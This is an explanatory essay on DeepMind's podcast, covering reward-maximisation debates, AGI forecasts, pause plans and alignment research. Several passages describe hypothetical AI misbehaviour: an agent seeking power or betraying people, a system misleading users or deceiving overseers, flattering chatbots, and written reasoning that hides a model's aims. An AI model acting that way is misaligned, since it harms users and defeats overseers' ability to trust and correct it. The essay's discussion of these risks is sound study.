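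In the notes to episode 5, DeepMind describes MuZero as "now generalising" to a range of important real-world tasks. Its announcement included only one, video compression for YouTube, and more modestly called the work a first step. The learning method generalised, but the researchers trained a separate MuZero for each game, and the YouTube version had different inputs and a redesigned network. Each trained version would have much the same weakness as Deep Blue by Legg and Hutter's measure, which is based on performance across many environments.

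### "Reward is Enough"

In 2021 Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a much larger claim in "Reward is Enough". They hypothesized that everything we call intelligence serves one purpose, to earn an agent as much reward as possible from its environment.

The idea that any goal can be expressed as earning as much reward as possible is older than the 2021 paper, and Precup's slides for McGill University (2022) trace it to Sutton. The paper went further and proposed that abilities including perception, language, social intelligence and general intelligence could all develop because they help an agent earn reward. A squirrel, for example, needs to see, remember and plan to find enough nuts, so the single aim of finding nuts could produce all three skills.

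"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a machine that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new tools and eventually run a company. The goal is trivial, but pursuing it without limit in a complicated world calls for almost every kind of intelligence.

This has some force as an argument about what is possible, but it offers little guidance on how to build anything. A course at McGill University, where Precup teaches, presents the paper as "a thought experiment". Herbert Roitblat was harsher in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). He called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that the paper repeated its thesis without specific evidence. His complaint is partly fair, because almost any skill looks useful for some reward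 once somebody already has it. A convincing test would have to start with a simple reward and show broad abilities developing from it.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accepted that maximising reward could explain some abilities but objected to combining all of an agent's aims into a single number. Animals balance hunger, pain, thirst and companionship, and the balance changes with the situation. An engineer can add several aims together with fixed weights, but some reasonable compromises are not the best choice under any set of weights. An agent that receives only the total also cannot adapt if people later decide that one aim matters more. Vamplew and colleagues wanted systems to track each aim separately, so that people could inspect the trade-offs and change them.

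They were more worried about safety. The pebble collector reminded them of a well-known thought experiment in which a very capable machine, told to make paperclips, enslaves humanity and uses up everything on Earth. They found it "concerning" that a paper calling for AGI did not discuss such risks or suggest what reward would make a system safe.

### Hadsell's question and Silver's answer

In episode 5, Raia Hadsell raises a practical objection about where such a reward would come from. She says that rewards are hard to design, and that it is hard to imagine one "so all-consuming that it would drive learning everything else". The difficulty is clear in her own field, robotics, where a robot working in a kitchen has no built-in score like a win or loss in chess.

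Silver tells Fry that the question is "slightly off the mark", because almost any reward might work in a complex enough environment. He says there could be many kinds of intelligence, since systems that control satellites, sail boats or play chess would each develop the abilities their goals require. He later adds that this is a hypothesis, and that he "cannot offer any guarantee" that powerful enough learning algorithms exist. He thinks the possibility of a complete path to AGI is reason enough to try very hard.

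Silver answers only half of Hadsell's question. If he is right, researchers do not need to find one special reward that produces intelligence, but they still have to find a reward that produces the behaviour they want. The YouTube project had shown how much work that can take, even for video compression.

His answer also relies heavily on the environment, and two other episodes suggest where its complexity might come from. In episode 3, Fry meets researchers who study cooperation, with examples that include Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances. Other agents are a rich source of learning because they adapt too, so a strategy that once worked may stop working. Episode 4 makes a similar case for having a body. A robot that drops a block learns something about weight and grip that it might never get from a description, and Fry explores the view that physical intelligence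 is a necessary part of intelligence. A model like Gopher has neither kind of experience because it learns from finished documents.

The listener who posted the excerpts on LessWrong was alarmed that Silver seemed to want to create general intelligence regardless of its goals or values. One commenter argued that Silver's claim made matters worse. If almost any reward leads to intelligence, it is because knowledge, resources and power help with almost any goal, and a paperclip maximiser would have the same reasons to seek them. Another commenter asked whether kindness might develop in the same way, and was told that an agent would cooperate only until it had learned enough to gain more by betrayal.

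The pebble collector persuades people to help because their help brings in more pebbles, so it would have no reason to protect them if they got in the way. This is the strongest criticism of what Silver says in the episode, because it follows from his own premise.

### What Silver said in 2025

Silver gave a different answer when he returned to the podcast on 10 April 2025 for the episode *Is Human Data Enough?* He now wanted people to state the goal in ordinary terms and the system to translate it into numbers it could pursue. Someone who wanted to be healthier might begin with a system that tracked their resting heart rate. If they later complained of anxiety, the system would take that into account too.

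Fry warned that the lowest possible resting heart rate is zero. Silver replied that people would give feedback when something felt wrong and the system would change its targets. He argued that a machine whose overall aim was human well-being would detect that too many paperclips were causing distress and stop making them. He said there was still "an enormous amount of research" to do on making this safe.

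This is a considerable change from 2022, when he treated the choice of reward as a problem researchers might not have to solve. By 2025 he was proposing that the reward come from people, with a small amount of human feedback guiding a great deal of trial and error. He had also moved towards Vamplew's position that a system should be able to adjust the balance between several aims. The LessWrong poster welcomed the shift.

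The plan depends on timely, reliable feedback. People may not notice slow harm, and some harm becomes permanent before anyone can object. A very capable system might also learn to keep its users content by misleading them. Vamplew and colleagues had acknowledged that a superintelligent system might be able to deceive its overseers, and their proposal did not fully solve the problem either.

### Text first, then reward

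By 2025 the two routes had largely merged. Developers still begin by training a network to predict text, as DeepMind did with Gopher. They then give it problems, let it make several attempts at each, score the attempts and adjust the network so that the better ones become more likely. In Legg and Hutter's loop, the text so far is the observation and the next word is the action.

Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. A network that began with random words would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have nothing to learn from. Training on text gives it a good starting point. Reward can then improve it beyond imitation, especially in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Mathematics was among the subjects in which Gopher had gained least from its size. In the abstract of his November 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience*, Silver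 (2025) included among his examples of learning from experience AlphaProof, the first AI system to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and DiscoRL, which found learning algorithms better than any that people had designed. The DiscoRL result bears on his 2022 caveat that he could not promise strong enough algorithms existed.

Hadsell's question is now part of everyday engineering, where people still have to decide what deserves credit, even for a task as narrow as looking things up. *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, published in October 2026, describes a reward for search agents, which are models that look up information before answering. The reward scores the final answer from 0 to 1 and adds a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in finding the right material. If five attempts all end in equally bad answers, only the bonus can show which was best. The researchers kept it small so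 that a perfect answer would always beat a completely wrong one that followed a good search. They tried several sizes of bonus on thousands of saved attempts to see how often each changed the ranking.

Silver thinks developers remain too dependent on human material. In a 2025 paper, he and Sutton argued that progress driven solely by human data was slowing and that systems should learn mainly from their own experience, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). Physics World reported that he told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that the deepest question about a machine is "how it can learn for itself to solve problems", and that giving it what people already know does not answer this.

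Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, has followed both routes. He co-authored the Gopher paper, and Google's *Be in the know of what's next* says his podcast interview traces the path from the company's early reinforcement learning to Gemini. Google DeepMind's description of the 19 November 2026 episode says he and Fry also discuss why real products are essential to building AGI, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Ten days later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, with models helping its scientists to design, train and debug new models.

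Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of Gemini who worked on both Gopher and the YouTube version of MuZero, says in Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with him, that the most important piece still missing is continual learning from real experience. He says the purpose of training after the text stage is to produce a general ability to learn new rules and adapt to new surroundings, more than to win at mathematics or coding. He favours remembering individual users with something like a personal library of files over training a separate network for each person. The model could then look up what happened last time, but its underlying network would stay the same.

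## AGI forecasts and responsibility, compared with Season 1

Fry also asks DeepMind's founders when AGI will arrive and what the company should do before then. She had discussed AGI and its risks with Hassabis at the end of Season 1 in 2019, and she returned to both subjects with him and Shane Legg in December 2025.

### Signposts without a date

Season 1 began with neuroscience. According to the American Mathematical Society's review, Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, explained in the first episode that people learn partly by replaying memories and that AI research uses a similar idea. Later episodes covered games, robots, medicine and ethics. In the seventh of the eight episodes, DeepMind's *Towards the future* (2019), Koray Kavukcuoglu described the search for a general-purpose learning system.

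In the Season 1 finale, *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis defined AGI as a human-level system that could do "pretty much" the full spectrum of human cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. He was waiting for several signposts, above all a Nobel-worthy discovery made by an AI system itself. Others were natural conversation and learning abstract concepts. He thought AI was "nowhere near" these abilities, though ChatGPT was holding fluent conversations about three years later.

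He gave no date for AGI in the 2019 interview. He used the phrase "decade or two" to describe when he expected to see certain safety research, and used it again in 2022 to forecast AGI. The 2019 interview therefore can't show whether his forecast changed between seasons. Legg was not among Season 1's listed guests.

### Who coined "AGI"

DeepMind calls Legg "the man who coined the phrase 'artificial general intelligence'" in its notes to episode 5 of Season 2. Legg gave a fuller history in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). His former colleague Ben Goertzel wanted to write a book about the old dream of machines that could do many different things, when most AI systems did only one. Legg suggested putting "general" in the name. Some years later they learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 paper for a conference on nanotechnology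 and security.

Legg had meant it as the name of a research field. People online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, so the word came to mean a kind of machine, and he now thinks he should perhaps have defined it at the start. One reader of the 2022 excerpts on LessWrong objected that "AGI" implies a sharp threshold, when people themselves vary enormously in what they can do. Legg's later answer was to describe levels:

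- **Minimal AGI** can do at least the cognitive things that people can typically do.
- **Full AGI** can do everything human minds can, including the work of great physicists and composers.
- **Artificial superintelligence** is far more capable than any person. Legg has tried several times to define it precisely and found serious problems with every attempt.

He would test for minimal AGI in two stages. A system would first attempt perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and failing any of them would rule it out. A team would then spend a month or more looking for an ordinary mental task it couldn't do, and could examine its inner workings. The test is strict, since a system that could write professional software would still fail if it couldn't count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram.

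### The forecasts

In episode 5, Legg says he has always felt there was a 50-50 chance of AGI "somewhere around 2030-ish" (5:09). He sees some chance of it within a decade if the next ten years bring as much progress as the last ten, and otherwise perhaps within three decades. Four weeks later, in episode 9, Hassabis tells Fry he "wouldn't be super surprised" to see it in the next decade or two (7:11).

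Legg had been publishing predictions for much longer. In his 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he put the most likely year at about 2025 and the average of his forecast at 2028. Hassabis gave his newer estimate in Google DeepMind's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025).

| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
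| Legg | 2009 | Most likely about 2025, average 2028 | 2018 to 2036, with 90% confidence |
| Hassabis | September 2019 | None | None |
| Legg | February 2022 | Even odds "around 2030-ish" | About 2030 |
| Hassabis | March 2022 | "Next decade or two" | 2032 to 2042 |
| Legg | December 2025 | Even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, full AGI three to six years later | 2028, then 2031 to 2034 |
| Hassabis | December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |

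In 2025 Fry praised Legg for staying "incredibly consistent". Legg's forecast dates have barely moved, but they may not always have referred to the same thing. His early forecasts were for "human level" AGI, while the 2028 date is now for minimal AGI. If he originally meant something closer to full AGI, his forecast has slipped by several years.

Hassabis became more optimistic about the timing. The early end of his range moved about two years earlier and the late end about seven. He and Legg also seem to disagree less than their headline dates suggest, because Legg's dates for full AGI fall inside Hassabis's range. Legg told Fry that people who argue about timelines are often using different definitions.

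The two men named similar gaps in the systems of late 2025. Legg said the systems were poor at visual reasoning and at learning new skills over a long period. Hassabis also wanted continual learning, and complained that a model could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make trivial mistakes in school mathematics. He put half his laboratory's effort into making systems larger and half into new ideas, and expected AGI to need both.

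Legg argued on physical grounds that machines will eventually far surpass human intelligence. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can use 200 million. Signals in the brain travel at about 30 metres per second, while those in a machine can approach the speed of light. This is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the upper limit, but it can't be used to predict when researchers will find the algorithms to use that capacity.

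Google DeepMind (2026) lists nine episodes from March to November 2026 and names neither man as a guest, so these remain their latest forecasts on the podcast. Legg's personal guess for minimal AGI was "probably about two" years, which would be the end of 2027.

### A pause for mathematics

In 2022, Fry asks whether DeepMind might have to stop at some point, and Hassabis describes a plan for developers to pause "the pushing of the performance" of their systems as AGI comes near (17:24). They would then study their existing systems in minute detail, and might even prove mathematically what those systems could and could not do. He imagines the world's best scientists gathering for this work like the Avengers. He says he has told the mathematician Terence Tao that it is more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

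The hope for proofs dates back at least to 2019, when Hassabis told Fry that researchers might have some within a few years. A proof needs an exact statement of what it should prove. An engineer might prove that a small network controlling a valve will never open it more than 80% for any sensor readings within a stated range. It is much harder to define "never deceives anyone" precisely enough for a mathematician to start work. More mathematicians would help with the proofs, but someone would first have to decide exactly what to prove.

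In the 2019 interview, Hassabis argued that DeepMind needed to stay ahead because people would listen to its views on ethics only if it was among the technical leaders. He did not propose a pause. A laboratory that paused alone would lose its lead and, by his reasoning, its influence. His plan to pause therefore makes most sense if the other leading developers stop too, and in the published excerpts he does not explain how to persuade them.

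A LessWrong reader saw this problem immediately and also asked why the research should wait for a pause. Researchers who started early could make progress even if the most famous mathematicians never joined them. This objection is hard to answer because studying current systems does not require anyone to stop building new ones.

The reader also doubted that the warning signs would come in time. In episode 9, Hassabis says he is looking for a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that holds up, or a system that chooses its own problem to solve (6:23). Any of these might appear only shortly before AGI, or after it. Developers could argue for years about whether an idea was original.

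Another commenter thought Hassabis was relying on a DeepMind safety committee with control over the company's intellectual property. The commenter suspected the committee was a rubber stamp that Google would ignore once a lot of money was at stake, and compared it to the promises Facebook made about advertising when it bought WhatsApp. Much of this was speculation about private arrangements. After Google merged its AI laboratories in 2023, the commenter added that there was no sign of the committee. Nolan reported that Hassabis stepped down as the merged laboratory's chief executive in August 2026, so he no longer runs the work he might have wanted to pause.

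### The race he did not plan

By December 2025 Hassabis was describing a "pretty crazy race condition", almost the opposite of a pause. He had originally planned to build towards AGI slowly in the laboratory, checking each step, while releasing useful offshoots such as AlphaFold. Instead, the commercial success of chatbots had set companies and even countries rushing to overtake each other, which made rigorous science harder. He also saw benefits, because far more money was coming into research and the public could try systems only a few months behind the best.

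He was now counting on other forms of restraint. He expected careless developers to lose customers, because businesses that use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will want to know the agents' limits. That gives developers a much stronger reason to protect their clients' data than to protect people who aren't their clients. He also hoped that if something did go wrong, it would be a "medium sized" incident that frightened governments into agreeing on basic international standards. Like the 2022 plan, this depends on a clear warning arriving while there is still time to act, and the warning would be an incident that had already harmed people.

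Neither he nor Fry mentioned the pause in that conversation. Legg came closer five days earlier, when he said global competition might make it impossible to stop the development of superintelligence. In that case, he thought, researchers had to work out how to make it "super ethical".

Both founders thought society was preparing too slowly. Legg had told the heads of Britain's leading universities that every department, from law to medicine, needed to work out what cheap machine intelligence would mean for its subject. He expected that within a few years, the work of a 100-person software team would need perhaps 20 people. Hassabis compared the coming change to the Industrial Revolution, but ten times as large and ten times as fast, and doubted that universal basic income would be enough on its own. In 2022 he had said that explaining AI to the public was part of the podcast's purpose.

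### Harms that do not need AGI

The seasons' ethics episodes are about systems that already exist. In DeepMind's *AI for everyone* (2019), Fry spoke to Verity Harding, a co-lead of the company's ethics group, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, among others. Harding worried that people would use AI in ways its makers had not intended, while Ibrahim stressed the responsibility that comes with making it widely available. William Isaac argued that an algorithm is not necessarily more objective than a person. He and his colleague Silvia Chiappa also explained how hard it is to define fairness, let alone measure it.

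Hassabis also said in that season's finale that DeepMind had committed not to work on military or surveillance uses. Google removed a similar pledge from its AI principles in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new version.

By Season 2, language models had made the list of possible harms much longer. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), whose lead author, Laura Weidinger, was a guest on episode 2, sorts 21 risks into six groups: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, deliberate misuse, harm from relying on a machine that seems human, and wider effects on jobs and the environment. The fifth group has proved especially relevant. In December 2025 Fry asked Hassabis about people who talk to chatbots so much that they radicalise themselves. He agreed that overly flattering systems had done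 harm, and said his team had tried to give Gemini a personality that pushes back.

Reducing one of these harms can make another worse. Episode 2's reading list includes *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, in which Johannes Welbl, Amelia Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried several ways to stop a model producing abuse. Simple methods greatly lowered the model's score on an automatic toxicity test, but also made it worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects.

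As an example with invented numbers, suppose a training collection has 1,000 posts that mention being gay, 100 of them abusive. An automatic filter trained on many insults containing the word "gay" treats the word itself as a sign of abuse. It removes 90 of the abusive posts, but also 270 of the 900 harmless ones. It removes only 3% of harmless posts on other subjects. The collection is now less toxic on average, and the developer's test score improves. But the model's training data has lost nearly a third of the ordinary writing in which gay people discuss their lives, and a teenager who asks the model about coming out may get a worse answer.

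The developer might then want to check whether the filter treats gay and straight writers equally. Standard fairness tests compare error rates between groups, so they require knowing each person's group. Nenad Tomasev, Kevin McKee, Jackie Kay and Shakir Mohamed discussed this difficulty in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021). Companies usually have no record of a person's sexual orientation, and asking for it can put people in danger where homosexuality is illegal. Guessing it would be worse. The reading list for DeepMind's episode *Fair for all* (2022) links to a report on one such attempt, software that supposedly identified gay people from their faces. The developer can compare how the filter treats posts about gay subjects and posts about other things, but that only partly answers the question, because many gay people write about other things too.

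Mohamed, McKee and Isaac were all guests on that episode, and Isaac had also appeared in the corresponding episode of Season 1. Mohamed, Isaac and Marie-Therese Png had written *Decolonial AI* (2020), which argues that AI can repeat colonial patterns of power. For example, companies may use poorly paid workers in one country to label data for customers in another, or try out systems where legal protection is weak. For the filter, this raises the question of who decided which words were toxic. Collecting more posts would not settle that, so the affected communities need a say in the design.

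### Alignment then and now

Alignment features more clearly in the written notes for Season 1 than in those for Season 2. In the 2019 episode *AI, Robot*, Fry discussed using AI safely with guests including the safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike. The episode's reading list includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of machines more capable than people, and work on training AI from human preferences. In the 2019 finale, Hassabis also mentioned Bostrom's concerns and said Legg led a team working on how to specify goals and values.

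The speakers in Season 2 discuss alignment, but none of the episode notes present it as a main subject. In episode 9, Hassabis says any general system will need something like a set of values, because whatever goal people give it becomes an incentive (13:09). If the goal is to keep humans happy, he asks which humans and what happiness means. He wants help from philosophers and social scientists. He states the problem well there but offers no method for solving it.

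The later podcast has gone further into methods. In August 2024 Fry devoted an episode to safety and alignment, with Anca Dragan. In December 2025 Legg explained what he calls "system two safety", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thought. Current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can read how a model weighs up a difficult choice. For example, a rule against lying would give the wrong answer if a lie could save someone from a killer, but a model that reasoned carefully could recognise the exception. Legg thought such a system might eventually behave more ethically than people, but he acknowledged that the written reasoning may not reflect what the model is trying to do.

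Researchers would need another way to look inside, and in July 2026 Fry discussed one with Neel Nanda, whose team works on interpretability, or understanding what happens within a network. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into a small number of active features at a time, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Google DeepMind's timecodes show that about ten minutes of the discussion covered monitoring written reasoning and nearly fourteen covered auditing models for safety. Hassabis had described an early version of this ambition in 2019, when DeepMind had a "virtual brain analytics" project inspired by scanners that show which parts of the human brain are active.

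An episode in June 2026 discussed agents, which Hassabis had said six months earlier might become worrying within two or three years. Its topics include delegation between agents, traps that other people set for them, and "cognitive monoculture", the danger that many agents with similar models will all make the same mistake. A proof about the limits of a single system, of the kind Hassabis hoped for in 2022, would not rule out this danger.
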